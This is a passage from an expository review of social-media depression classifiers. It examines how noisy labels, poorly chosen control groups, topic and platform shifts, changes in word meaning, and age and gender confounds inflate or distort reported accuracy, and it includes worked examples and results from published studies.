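The false-alarm rate is distorted even more. If the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 in both groups, it appears to flag 16% of controls in the well-diagnosed group and 25% in the underdiagnosed one. Most of the extra apparent false alarms are people with undiagnosed depression. If a developer responded by raising the cut-off for that group, the classifier would miss more of these people.

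Unequal label errors can also hide a real gap in performance between groups. Suppose the classifier has a true AUC of 0.80 in one group and 0.75 in another, and $b$ is 0.02 in both. If people in the first group diagnose themselves more often, so that $a$ is 0.25 there and 0.10 in the second group, the measured AUC is 0.72 in both groups.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, show that forcing a classifier to treat groups equally can make its results worse when the labels are wrong. In one of their invented examples, group A's labels are all correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. The best single classifier for the pooled data finds every actual positive in A and two thirds of those in B. When they require equal sensitivity in the two groups, as measured by the labels, the new classifier appears to find half the positives in each group.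 It actually finds half in A and still two thirds in B, so the requirement harms A without helping B. In their experiments on real data, the same requirement led to classifiers that could not tell positives from negatives at all.

This problem affects studies of racial gaps that use self-reported diagnoses as labels, such as *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*.

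### Errors that follow the text

Systematic errors can raise a test score because the same rule produces both the training and test labels. A classifier that learns the rule instead of the illness then does well on the test.

An invented example shows how much label errors can inflate a test score. One person in five talks openly online about private matters, one in ten is depressed, and openness is unrelated to depression. Developers label people as depressed if they announce a diagnosis, which only open people do, and draw controls at random. A classifier that detects only openness gives a high score to everyone labelled depressed and to one control in five, so its measured AUC is 0.90. Its true AUC for detecting depression is 0.50, because depressed people are no more open than anyone else.

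Everyone labelled depressed in this example is depressed, but the quiet depressed people are missing from that group. Applying the formula for random errors here, with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.10$, would move the score in the wrong direction, from 0.90 to 0.94. A new test set collected by the same rule would give 0.90 again.

Real data sets are less extreme, but the CLPsych data show signs of the same effect. In 2018–2021, only 31 of 79 people in the depression group showed any evidence of depression, and 5 of 40 controls did. If those figures are right and the errors are random, even a perfect classifier could not score above 0.63. Harrigian and Dredze's simple word-based classifier scored 0.68. Even if none of the controls was depressed, the maximum would be only 0.70, and a classifier would have to be nearly perfect to score 0.68. So unless their reader overlooked a lot of depression, the classifier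 was picking up something else, such as a habit of oversharing.

Li and colleagues found some contrary evidence. They trained classifiers to find depressed Weibo users whose symptoms recurred over time but who had not stated a diagnosis. When they added users who had stated one to the training examples, performance mostly held steady or improved. Data from people who disclose a diagnosis therefore seem to help a classifier find depressed people who don't. But the depressed users and the controls all came from one data set, so any trait that the collection method gave the whole depressed group could produce the same result.

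Labels written by LLMs can also contain errors that depend on a tweet's wording. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection*, studied 3,132 tweets that experts had judged, half of them as depressed. Of the depressed tweets, 27% contained no word such as "depressed" or "depression", while 22% of the others did contain one, sometimes because they were about another person. The LLMs they tested leaned towards "depressed" when such a word was present and away from it when none was. If a developer used one of these LLMs to label both the training and the test tweets, a classifier that only searched for such words would get a high score. Shao and colleagues kept only tweets on which the experts were more than 95% confident, so ordinary tweets are probably harder to label.

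### Human labels and automatic labels

If automatic labels favour models that rely on vocabulary, then word-based features should help more on automatically labelled data than on data labelled by people. *The Divergence Hypothesis* (Hassan, 2026) tested this idea on 12,906 English posts about stress, not depression, from four data sets. In two of them, human annotators had judged whether each post expressed distress. The other two were labelled automatically. The Twitter set counted a post as positive if its author had reported a mental health diagnosis, and the Reddit set based its labels on communities and keywords.

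Hassan trained linear classifiers on 154 "style" features, such as sentence rhythm, punctuation and the use of negation, then added 500 short character sequences as word features. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 for stressed posts and the F1 for the rest.

| Data set | Labels | Style only | Style and word features | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (Dreaddit) | Human | 0.739 | 0.679 | −0.060 |
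| Twitter | Human | 0.701 | 0.617 | −0.084 |
| Twitter | Automatic | 0.504 | 0.567 | +0.063 |
| Reddit | Automatic | 0.681 | 0.658 | −0.023 |

On average, adding word features cut macro-F1 by 0.072 on human labels and raised it by 0.020 on automatic ones. Hassan also looked at 800 posts individually. The style classifier corrected 253 of the word classifier's mistakes. Of these, 195 were false alarms set off by keywords, such as an advertisement for a toy tagged "#Stress", and 58 were missed posts that expressed distress without using stress vocabulary.

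The result is only weak evidence that proxy labels lead models to learn the wrong signals. The average gain of 0.020 combines a clear gain on Twitter with a small loss on Reddit, so only one of the two automatically labelled data sets matched the prediction. Stress keywords had been removed from the human-labelled Twitter set, which alone would make word features less useful there. The style features also depend partly on vocabulary, since 110 of the 154 count words in categories such as emotion.

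The human and automatic Twitter labels also measure different things, because a person with a diagnosis writes many posts that express no distress. Nobody measured how well the annotators of the human Twitter set agreed with one another.

Hassan's main statistical test, a bootstrap, indicates that the difference between label sources is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples of posts from the same four data sets, so it can't show whether other data sets would behave in the same way. A permutation test, which Hassan describes as more conservative, gave p = 0.092, or 0.166 after correction for multiple testing. Neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

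When Hassan compared only the two Twitter sets, which removes differences between platforms, style features scored about 0.04 higher than word features on human labels but about 0.02 lower on automatic labels. This gives some support to the idea that the type of label affects which features score higher, but Hassan says that settling the question would take a single set of posts from one platform with both kinds of label.

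### Remedies and their limits

If errors are random, a developer who cares only about AUC or balanced error can train on the noisy labels as if they were correct. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) describes training methods for this that do not require knowing the error rates. A developer who wants to maximize ordinary accuracy usually has to change the classifier's cut-off. Suppose 20% of the depressed people in a collection lack the label "depressed" and 2% of the others have it. Under a rule from Menon and colleagues, a classifier trained on these labels should flag anyone whose estimated chance of carrying the label is above 41%, instead of 50%.

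The developer needs the error rates to make this correction. Menon and colleagues estimate them from the classifier's output. If the people who look most certainly depressed carry the label only 80% of the time, the estimate is that one depressed person in five is missing the label. This works only if some people's posts make it certain that they are depressed and other people's posts make it certain that they are not. Few post histories are that clear, and where they aren't, the method counts ordinary uncertainty as label error and its estimate is too high. Systematic errors make the estimate too low. If the most obviously depressed people are those who disclose a diagnosis, nearly all of them will carry the label, and the method will find almost no errors even though many depressed people who post less openly are in the control group.

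Wang and colleagues adapt this kind of correction to fairness by using separate error rates for each group. It improved both accuracy and fairness in their experiments, but the simpler of their two versions requires each group's error rates in advance, and the other has to estimate them from the noisy data.

Another option is to find the wrong labels and change them. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) notes that methods for correcting labels are less developed than methods for detecting errors. Correction works best when the evidence is in the post. In *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (2026), for example, a model changed the topic label of a post describing a suicide attempt from "self-esteem" to "self-harm". These methods can't find a depressed person in the control group who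 never writes about their depression. A correction model trained on disclosures could even make the labels worse, by treating the correct label of a depressed person with few obvious signs as a mistake.

The most direct remedy is a small test set with trustworthy labels, but small sets give imprecise estimates. With 50 depressed people and 50 others, the estimate of a true AUC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09, which is as large as the distortion in the first worked example. A fairness test needs enough people in every group.

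The labels also need to be more accurate than they often are. Suppose a developer gives the PHQ-9 to 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, and uses the common cut-off of 10. At a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, the questionnaire flags 85 depressed people and 135 others, so $a$ is 0.61. If these errors were random, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.80 would have a measured AUC of 0.61. The measured AUC would probably be higher in practice, because people wrongly flagged are often anxious or distressed and may write like depressed people. Clinical interviews would remove much of this error, but the people who agree to discuss their mental health with a researcher may again be those who are more open about it.

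## Control groups, topics, platforms and time

A depression classifier learns whatever separates the people labelled depressed from the control group, so the choice of controls matters as much as the labels. If developers take their depressed users from a support forum and their controls from elsewhere on the same site, a classifier can separate the groups just by whether they write about mental health.

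A classifier that only detects whether someone writes about mental health can score well on a dataset like this and poorly elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, 90% of the forum members and 5% of the controls write about mental health, which gives the classifier an AUC of 0.925. Across the whole site, perhaps 30% of depressed people and 10% of everyone else write about it, and the AUC falls to 0.60. The classifier then misses most of the depressed people, who are posting about topics such as football or cooking, and wrongly flags people such as psychology students and worried parents.

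### Three Reddit data sets with different controls

Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, trained the same kind of model on three Reddit data sets and tested each version on all three. The data sets differ in how their developers chose people:

- TRT (Topic-Restricted Text) has 6,805 depressed users, all members of r/depression, and 57,155 controls from r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum.
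- eRisk 2018 has 214 users who reported a diagnosis and 1,493 controls. It keeps posts from mental health forums.
- RSDD (Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis) has about 9,000 users who reported a diagnosis and 107,000 controls matched to them. It leaves out posts from mental health forums.

The model was BERT, a neural network pre-trained on general text, with a small classifier on top. The table gives its AUC.

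| Trained on | Tested on TRT | Tested on eRisk | Tested on RSDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| eRisk | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| RSDD | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

When training and test users came from the same data set, BERT's F1 score was 0.82 on TRT, 0.71 on a third data set and 0.53 on RSDD. A developer going only by these results would choose the TRT model, but it had the worst result of all when Nguyen and colleagues tested it on RSDD. The RSDD model's score barely dropped when it was tested on other data.

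The TRT model's results are consistent with it having learned a topic. On eRisk, which keeps the mental health posts, it did as well as the model trained on RSDD. On RSDD, which lacks those posts, it did far worse than even the model trained on eRisk's few depressed users. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the cause is the r/AskReddit controls, who may differ from r/depression members in topic or style. But TRT's "depressed" labels were also assigned differently from those in the other two datasets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the controls.

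### Removing the topic and matching the users

The usual fix is to delete posts that reveal the topic and then choose controls who otherwise resemble the depressed users. *SMHD*, which extends RSDD's method from depression to nine conditions, describes the procedure in detail.

The developers deleted every post made in a mental health forum and every post containing a mental health term, such as the name of a condition or the phrase "suffering from". They kept a diagnosed user only if at least 50 posts remained. Controls also needed at least 50 posts, and could never have posted in a mental health forum or used one of the terms. The developers then matched each diagnosed user with nine controls who had each posted in at least one of the same forums and had between half and twice as many posts as that user.

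With these controls the task became much harder. The best of five classifiers, a shallow neural network, had an F1 of 0.54 for depression. This is close to BERT's 0.53 on RSDD and far below its 0.82 on TRT. The models differ, but about one user in ten is depressed in each of these collections. The remaining language differences were small. Users with depression wrote "I", "me" and "my" more often than controls, by 0.23 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, a classifier using only this difference would have an AUC of about 0.56.

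Some differences that may be unrelated to illness also remained. Controls averaged 310 posts and users with depression 162, a gap close to the largest that the matching rule allowed. If the developers compared post counts before deleting the mental health posts, the deletion would explain part of the gap. The controls' posts were also shorter, at 26 words or word fragments against 45. The developers note that these differences may be a real sign of some conditions, and that researchers can remove them by trimming every user's data to the same number and length of posts.

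Deleting a person's posts about depression can leave related ones, such as posts about sick leave or a bad night on new tablets. The developers found that diagnosed users were more likely than controls to use terms such as "depressed" in almost any forum, including r/politics, so they excluded every control who had ever used such a term. They acknowledge that their lists of terms and forums may be incomplete.

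SMHD's strict rule for controls excludes anyone who mentions mental health. Many people without depression mention it because they have a depressed friend, work as nurses or have read a news story, so a test on SMHD cannot show how often a classifier would wrongly flag them. The rule also shrank the pool of controls so much that 16,542 of the 36,948 diagnosed users (45%) had fewer than nine controls each. The developers put those users into a separate data set, so the main one over-represents people who use forums where suitable controls are easy to find.

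Matching can also remove signs of illness. Someone whose depression involves a loss of interest may leave hobby forums, and matching people on the forums they use hides that change from the classifier. Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. A researcher studying whether depression changes how people write about the same subject should match on subject, but a service that screens everyone on a site will encounter people who differ in both what they write about and how they write.

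In *Then and Now*, their follow-up of the CLPsych 2015 Twitter data, Harrigian and Dredze recommend propensity score matching. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person belongs to the depression group, given a set of traits. For example, a statistical model might use someone's posting volume, interests and age to estimate a probability of 30%, and the researcher would pair that person with a control who also scores 30%. The two people may differ on any single trait, but across many pairs the depression and control groups have similar traits overall. This is more practical than finding a control who matches each person on every trait.

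The method balances only the traits that go into the score. Nobody records how open people are about private matters, for example, so a score based on age and posting volume leaves that difference in place. Harrigian and Dredze suggest adding traits inferred by other classifiers, or embeddings that summarise everything a user writes. Embeddings could capture confounds nobody thought of, but they also capture signs of depression. A control whose posts closely resemble a depressed person's is more likely than a random user to be depressed, so matching too closely on language may put more people with undiagnosed depression into the control group. Harrigian and Dredze accept that researchers will use different matching criteria, but consider using none potentially worse.

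### Fan accounts and horoscopes

The CLPsych organisers matched their groups by inferred age and gender, but their data still contained unexpected shortcuts. Harrigian and Dredze found these by listing the words and phrases that most influenced a classifier and reading the tweets they came from. The depression group had a surplus of fan accounts, including fans of the singers Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and of tweets reporting account statistics such as new followers. The control group had an unusual number of daily horoscopes.

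The fan accounts have some connection with depression, because fans were discussing the mental health of young celebrities at the time. Harrigian and Dredze found no clear clinical explanation for the follower counts or the horoscopes. Even a simple model can pick up such shortcuts. The organisers' own entry scored each five-character sequence by how much more common it was in one group, so each follower-count tweet, with its fixed wording, would push a user's score towards "depressed", and each horoscope would push it the other way.

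Harrigian and Dredze filtered tweets by keyword before their classification experiments to limit such effects, but that works only for artefacts that somebody has noticed. They also think the depression group's oversharing about taboo subjects turns depression detection into "essentially, a topic-classification task". Support forum data has the same problem with different subjects, and deleting mental health terms does not address it.

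They advise looking for artefacts before training a final model. One technique is to rank all posts by how much removing each one from its user's history lowers the estimated probability of depression. Reading the top-ranked posts began to produce insights after a few dozen examples, which is little work given how many studies a flawed data set can affect. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025), an overview of 310 papers published between 2019 and 2024, lists the CLPsych collection and eRisk among the most used data sets.

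### From one platform to another

Moving a classifier between platforms changes the users, the topics and the form of the posts at once. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained classifiers to detect depression in individual users and tested how well they worked on other platforms. Their released code lists two Twitter datasets, CLPsych 2015 and the larger Multi-Task Learning, and three Reddit datasets, TRT, RSDD and SMHD.

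They found that a classifier lost substantial accuracy when moved between platforms, and that several unreliable confounds could lead researchers to overestimate accuracy. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the study examined factors including the number of users, the share who were depressed, differences in time period between the training and test data, the delay before a model goes into use, and the bias from relying on people who disclose a diagnosis. Several of these can differ between two data sets from the same platform, so a poor result on a new platform does not by itself show that the change of platform caused it.

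The same difficulty affects a much larger reported drop. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four neural networks on 35,556 posts from a collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle, each labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. They tested the networks on other posts from the same collection, a set of Reddit comments and a set of tweets. The table gives the range for three of the networks and leaves out the fourth, whose developers had already trained it on the collection that supplied the Reddit comments.

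| Test set | Posts | What counts as "depression" | Average words per post | AUC, average of all four labels | AUC, depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 7,620 | The collection's own label | 118 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reddit | 6,257 | Sadness, grief, remorse or disappointment | 14 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Twitter | 2,883 | Sadness | 19 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.59–0.61 |

Performance fell further at the networks' usual cut-offs. BERT's sensitivity for posts labelled depression was 83 percentage points lower on Reddit than on Kaggle. The average gap between the networks' confidence scores and their actual accuracy also grew, from about 6 percentage points on Kaggle to 50 or more on Twitter.

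Pall and Yadav attribute these falls to the change of platform, but the meaning of the labels changed too. The Reddit and Twitter posts came from data sets about emotions, and they converted the emotions into clinical categories, so someone who tweets sadly about a lost football match counts as a case of depression. A classifier that correctly leaves this tweet unflagged gets a worse score.

This effect alone could produce a drop as large as the one reported. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of the posts relabelled "depression" show no depression, that 5% of the other posts do show it, and that these errors do not depend on the wording. By the formula for random label errors, a classifier that kept its true AUC of 0.98 on the new platform would have a measured AUC of 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.62. Real errors would depend on the wording, so this is only a rough guide.

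Pall and Yadav tested whether the conversion mattered by regrouping the categories in three other ways, for example as "normal" against everything else. The AUC still fell by 27% to 37% on Reddit and by 35% to 39% on Twitter, and they conclude that the conversion is not responsible. But every version starts from the same emotion labels, and regrouping them cannot make a sad comment evidence of depression. Two of the schemes also gave identical figures in all eight comparisons, so they may amount to a single check. Pall and Yadav concede that separating the two explanations would require human clinical labels on the Reddit and Twitter posts.

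They also tried two remedies that use a small set of labelled posts from the new platform, 625 for Reddit and 286 for Twitter. The first, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. It cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by 88% on average but barely changed the AUC. The second, three more rounds of training on those posts, raised the AUC by 0.22 on average in a single run.

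The networks could have produced that second result either by adapting to the platform or by learning that "depression" now meant sadness. The largest gain on Twitter, from 0.61 to 0.96, favours the change of label as the explanation, because it came from a network already trained to recognise emotions. Pall and Yadav advise caution about this figure because the sample was so small.

They also compared the ten words that most affected each network's answer for each label. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the Kaggle and Twitter lists had no word in common. They acknowledge that their method for ranking words is unstable, and they applied it to only 200 posts per platform.

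The Kaggle training posts also came from several social media platforms, and the test posts were far shorter. The networks processed only the first 64 words or word fragments of each post, which cut off the end of 59% of the Kaggle posts. The study is good evidence that a classifier with an AUC of 0.99 on its own data can be nearly useless on other data, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a depression classifier would lose by moving from Reddit to Twitter with the same definition of depression.

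Some results are much better. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) describes a language model that its developers first trained further on Reddit text about depression, anxiety and PTSD. It reached an F1 of 0.82 on a Twitter test and 0.81 on Reddit posts from a wider mix of communities. Both tests were about stress, not depression. The results show that training a language model on Reddit posts can help with a related task on Twitter, but not that a finished depression classifier would transfer between the two platforms.

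### Words that change meaning

A classifier can also fail on the platform it was built for, because people's language changes. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, distinguish three kinds of change. People use new words for old ideas, give old words new meanings, or keep the meanings but talk about different things. The paper's case study is the COVID-19 pandemic, because many researchers used social media to estimate whether depression was rising.

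One team applied a neural classifier to Reddit users in general and estimated that depression had risen by more than 50%, but another team analysed the topics in three mental health support forums and found evidence of the opposite.

Changes in language could account for some of the disagreement. Several words associated with depression became more common in March 2020 for other reasons. "Panic" often referred to the rush to buy toilet paper, "eviction" to the ban on evicting tenants and "vulnerable" to people at medical risk from the virus, while "isolated" appeared mainly in talk of the pandemic. Use of the word "suicide" had peaked earlier, in August 2019, after the death of Jeffrey Epstein. A method that counts keywords would record all of these increases as worsening mental health. A classifier that weighs thousands of words together is more likely to distinguish these uses, but may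 still confuse them.

To find the unstable words, Harrigian and Dredze used a method by Gonen and colleagues. It builds a separate set of word embeddings for each period and compares each word's nearest neighbours. The stability of a word $w$ between periods $P$ and $Q$ is

$$S(w) = \frac{|\,\text{nb}_P(w) \cap \text{nb}_Q(w)\,|}{k},$$

where $\text{nb}_P(w)$ is the set of the $k$ words closest to $w$ in period $P$. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of "isolated" are "lonely", "alone", "withdrawn", "remote" and "abandoned" in 2019, and "quarantined", "alone", "distancing", "remote" and "infected" in 2020 (an invented example). Two of the five are the same, so the stability is 0.4. The calculation needs text from both periods but no labels, which is useful because nobody has labels for the present.

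Harrigian and Dredze then trained classifiers on older posts and tested them on later ones, using different vocabularies. The table gives the F1 scores for some of their tests.

| Data set | Trained on | Tested on | Whole vocabulary | Words found in both periods | Words with stable meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLPsych (Twitter) | 2012–2013 | 2013–2014 | 0.656 | 0.677 | 0.715 |
| Multi-Task Learning (Twitter) | 2012–2013 | 2015–2016 | 0.699 | 0.775 | 0.783 |
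| Multi-Task Learning (Twitter) | 2012–2015 | 2015–2016 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| TRT (Reddit) | 2016–2019 | 2019–2020 | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.674 |
| SMHD (Reddit) | 2013–2017 | 2017–2018 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.808 |

Choosing stable words helped most when the training data covered a single year of tweets. Even then, much of the gain on the Multi-Task Learning data came from dropping words that did not occur in both periods. The choice of vocabulary hardly affected F1 with more years of training data or on Reddit.

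Harrigian and Dredze applied their depression classifiers to 25,379 Twitter users and 40,671 Reddit users who had posted regularly between January 2019 and July 2020. Including just a few unstable words, whose meaning shifts over time, could significantly change the estimated trend in depression, even though classifiers with and without those words performed almost identically on past labelled data. A public health agency could therefore get different estimates for the pandemic from two classifiers and be unable to choose between them by their test scores.

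Retraining on recent posts requires recent labels, because newer text with old labels does not necessarily improve a classifier. In the CLPsych follow-up, a classifier trained on the 2018–2021 tweets of people labelled years earlier had an AUC of 0.65 on the oldest tweets, compared with 0.71 for one trained on tweets from that same period.

### Building the model around symptoms

A classifier that can use any word will use words about horoscopes if they help separate depressed users from controls. Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting the classifier to signs of the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire.

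They began with lists of phrases for each symptom, such as "can't sleep", and searched for them in posts from 127 mental health forums and from SMHD. They discarded matches in posts that were cheerful, hypothetical, negated or about somebody else. They created counterexamples by changing words in some of the real matches, such as "I" to "she" or "tired" to "never tired". They then trained nine small classifiers on these examples, one per symptom.

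Each post then becomes a list of nine scores. A final network slides over a user's posts in chronological order and combines the scores into one prediction for that user. The researchers kept the symptom classifiers fixed while training this network so that the classifiers could not learn other differences between the two groups. They also tried adding up scores over two-week windows, as the questionnaire does, but many windows held too few posts and the results were worse.

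The next table compares this symptom model with unrestricted BERT whenever the training and test data came from different data sets.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, F1 | Symptom model, F1 | BERT, AUC | Symptom model, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | eRisk | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
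| eRisk | RSDD | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

On average, the symptom model raised the F1 from 0.36 to 0.43 and the AUC from 0.80 to 0.83. Most of the gain in F1 came from the two rows where the models were trained on TRT, the data set with the r/AskReddit controls. In the other four rows, the average F1 rose only from 0.44 to 0.46. So restricting a model to symptoms seems to help mainly when the control group in the training data is badly chosen.

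In the first row, BERT ranked the eRisk users almost as well as the symptom model did, but its F1 was only 0.15, probably because the cut-off it learned on TRT was wrong for eRisk. Choosing a new cut-off would have recovered some of the difference in F1 without using symptoms.

A second version of the symptom model passes on more detail about each post than the nine scores. Its F1 was significantly higher than BERT's in five of the six transfers and not significantly different in the other. A third version adds a tenth score, which the network can use for any information that improves its predictions. On users from the data set it was trained on, this version was usually more accurate than the one with nine scores. But when it was trained on TRT and tested on RSDD, its AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.78 for the nine-score version, because the tenth score let the network use the shortcuts again.

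The restriction lowers accuracy somewhat on familiar data, but a clinician can check which posts produced the answer. The symptom model's AUC was 0.92 on TRT, 0.87 on eRisk and 0.85 on RSDD, compared with BERT's 0.98, 0.95 and 0.86. For one depressed eRisk user, the symptom model relied most on a post about low confidence and having no friends or fun left. BERT's two most influential posts were about days spent alone in a room and worries about life after college. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such everyday complaints may have separated the two groups in TRT, where BERT had learned them.

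Symptom models also have shortcuts, because their symptom classifiers make mistakes. On 900 hand-labelled posts, the classifiers' F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating problems. They typically misread phrases like "I can't concentrate on that movie", which sound like a symptom but need not be one. They also depended heavily on text from mental health forums, and their average F1 fell by nearly 0.23 without it. A model built on them may therefore still respond to how people write in those forums. All three data sets come from Reddit, so the experiment did not test a change of platform.

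Nguyen and colleagues also compared the symptom model with GPT-3, then a leading LLM, on samples of 100 depressed users and 100 controls. GPT-3 was given four example posts for each label from one data set and had an F1 between 0.49 and 0.61 on the others. The nine-score symptom model had an F1 between 0.62 and 0.85. Flagging everyone in such a sample would give an F1 of 0.67. GPT-3 scored below that every time, and the symptom model did so twice. The comparison favored the symptom model, which had hundreds of posts per user, while GPT-3 could take in only a few.

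Current LLMs accept far more text than earlier models, and developers have used them to work through symptoms. The system by Xu and colleagues, for example, fills in the BDI-II item by item. It was not trained on a control group, so it could not learn a shortcut from one, but its accuracy still differed between the two Reddit collections its developers tested it on.

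## Age and gender as stand-ins for depression

Developers can easily delete horoscopes or fan accounts once they notice them. Signs of age and gender are harder to remove, because age and gender affect almost everything a person writes. Both are linked to depression, so a classifier can beat chance by recognising the writer's age or gender, without detecting depression itself.

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* cites two US surveys in which women were 1.89 and 1.86 times as likely as men to have depression. Both surveys assessed participants directly instead of counting doctors' diagnoses. The first counted people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and its rates in *QuickStats* (Brody, Hughes and Seitz, 2018) add up to 10.4% of women and 5.5% of men. In the second, described in *Epidemiology of Adult DSM-5 Major Depressive Disorder and Its Specifiers*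 (2018), interviewers questioned 36,309 adults and applied the DSM-5 criteria.

*Multi-Task Learning for Mental Health* (Benton, Mitchell and Hovy, 2017) lists several programs that predict age or gender from social media text. A simple word-based program in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* predicted gender correctly 83.3% of the time. In the same study, women tended to use first-person pronouns more than men in both the depression and control groups. A classifier that treats these pronouns as a sign of depression will therefore tend to give women higher depression scores.

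### What gender alone can predict

Twitter has roughly equal numbers of men and women in the US. If the 1.89 ratio of depressed women to depressed men holds there, women make up 1.89 / 2.89 = 65% of depressed users. Suppose developers collect 1,000 depressed users and 1,000 random controls, and half of the controls are women. A model that uses only gender and flags every woman as depressed would miss every depressed man. It would still correctly classify 654 depressed users and 500 controls, for an accuracy of 58% and an AUC of 0.58.

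A real classifier combines gender with other evidence. Suppose a woman and a man write posts that, gender aside, are equally typical of depressed users and controls, so that a model ignoring gender would give each a 50% probability of depression. Women are 1.31 times as common among the depressed users as among the controls, and men are 0.69 times as common. A model that has learned this difference gives the woman a 57% probability and the man 41%. With a cut-off of 50%, it flags the woman and not the man solely because of gender.

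The size of the effect depends on the survey used. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) reports newer PHQ-9 data, from 2021 to 2023, for people aged 12 and over. The rates were 16.0% for females and 10.1% for males, a ratio of 1.58, which would bring the gender-only model down to 56%. The rate also fell with age, from 19.2% at ages 12 to 19 to 8.7% at 60 and over. Teenage girls had more than twice the rate of teenage boys (26.5% against 12.2%).

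### Age, gender and personality on Twitter

*The Role of Personality, Age and Gender in Tweeting about Mental Illnesses* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2015) tested how well such traits predict mental illness in real data. The study used 483 Twitter users who reported a depression diagnosis, 370 who reported PTSD and 1,104 randomly drawn, unmatched controls. A program trained on about 70,000 Facebook users estimated each person's age, gender and scores on five personality traits from their tweets. The researchers trained classifiers on these estimates alone and compared them with a classifier that used words and short phrases. The table gives the AUC.

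| Information used | Depression against controls | Depression against PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.557 | 0.801 |
| Gender | 0.559 | 0.522 |
| Age and gender | 0.590 | 0.800 |
| Five personality traits | 0.784 | 0.777 |
| Personality, age and gender | 0.783 | 0.806 |
| Words and short phrases | 0.859 | 0.812 |

In distinguishing the depression group from controls, gender alone scored close to what would be expected from the survey ratios, and adding age raised the score a little. Together they still scored well below the word-based classifier, so most of what that classifier learned was something other than age and gender. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues held age and gender constant, the words most typical of the depression group still included "depressed", "crying", "therapy", "meds" and "I used to".

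Age was a serious confound in the comparison between depression and PTSD. The users with PTSD were older, and estimated age distinguished them from users with depression almost as well as more than 12,000 words and phrases did. The researchers expect that a tool built this way would diagnose PTSD too often in older people.

Personality is harder to interpret. Neuroticism alone predicted depression with an AUC of 0.732, but the program estimated it from the same tweets. Such a program will give a high neuroticism score to someone who tweets about feeling hopeless, so the personality scores probably reflect signs of depression as well as lasting traits.

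### What matching removes and what it leaves

If every depressed user has a control of the same age and gender, a model that uses only those two traits scores 50%. Matching is one of the easiest improvements a developer can make. But developers usually have to guess users' ages and genders, and wrong guesses leave some differences in these traits between the groups.

Suppose the program that predicts gender is right five times out of six for both sexes, about the accuracy quoted above. In the earlier example, 65% of the depressed users are women, but the program labels only 60% of them as women. The developers then pick controls so that the program also labels 60% of them as women. Because of the program's errors, only 57% of those controls are women. Matching has therefore removed less than half of the original gap between the groups, and a model given only each user's true gender would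 still score 54%.

A depression classifier can use the gender differences left after matching only if it recognises gender better than the matching program did. A modern language model quite likely does, since *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* describes the programs behind the age and gender estimates in the CLPsych Twitter data as outdated. The matching program's mistakes may also be related to depression. If a depressed man writes "I" and "me" a lot, the program could classify him as a woman, and the developers would then compare him with a woman.

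Even when the two groups are matched by age and gender, they may not resemble the population. The same study found too many women in the CLPsych data and in a larger Twitter collection, even after allowing for women's higher rate of depression. A classifier that uses either dataset is therefore trained on relatively few depressed men.

Successful matching can also cause errors. If women really are at higher risk, a matched data set hides this. Suppose a person's posts contain evidence that multiplies the odds of depression by four. With the 2013–2016 survey rates, the right estimate is 32% for a woman and 19% for a man. A classifier that ignores gender and starts from the average rate estimates 26% for both, which is too low for the woman and too high for the man. A developer can avoid this by training on matched data and then adjusting the estimates with the survey rates for each gender,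 provided those rates are right.

### Whether a classifier should know a person's age and gender

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues argue for adjusting for age and gender, so that a model does not treat language typical of a group as a sign of illness. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) take this further with voice recordings in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*. Alongside the main model, they train a small one that uses only gender, then subtract its contribution from the final prediction. They report fairer results and better overall performance.

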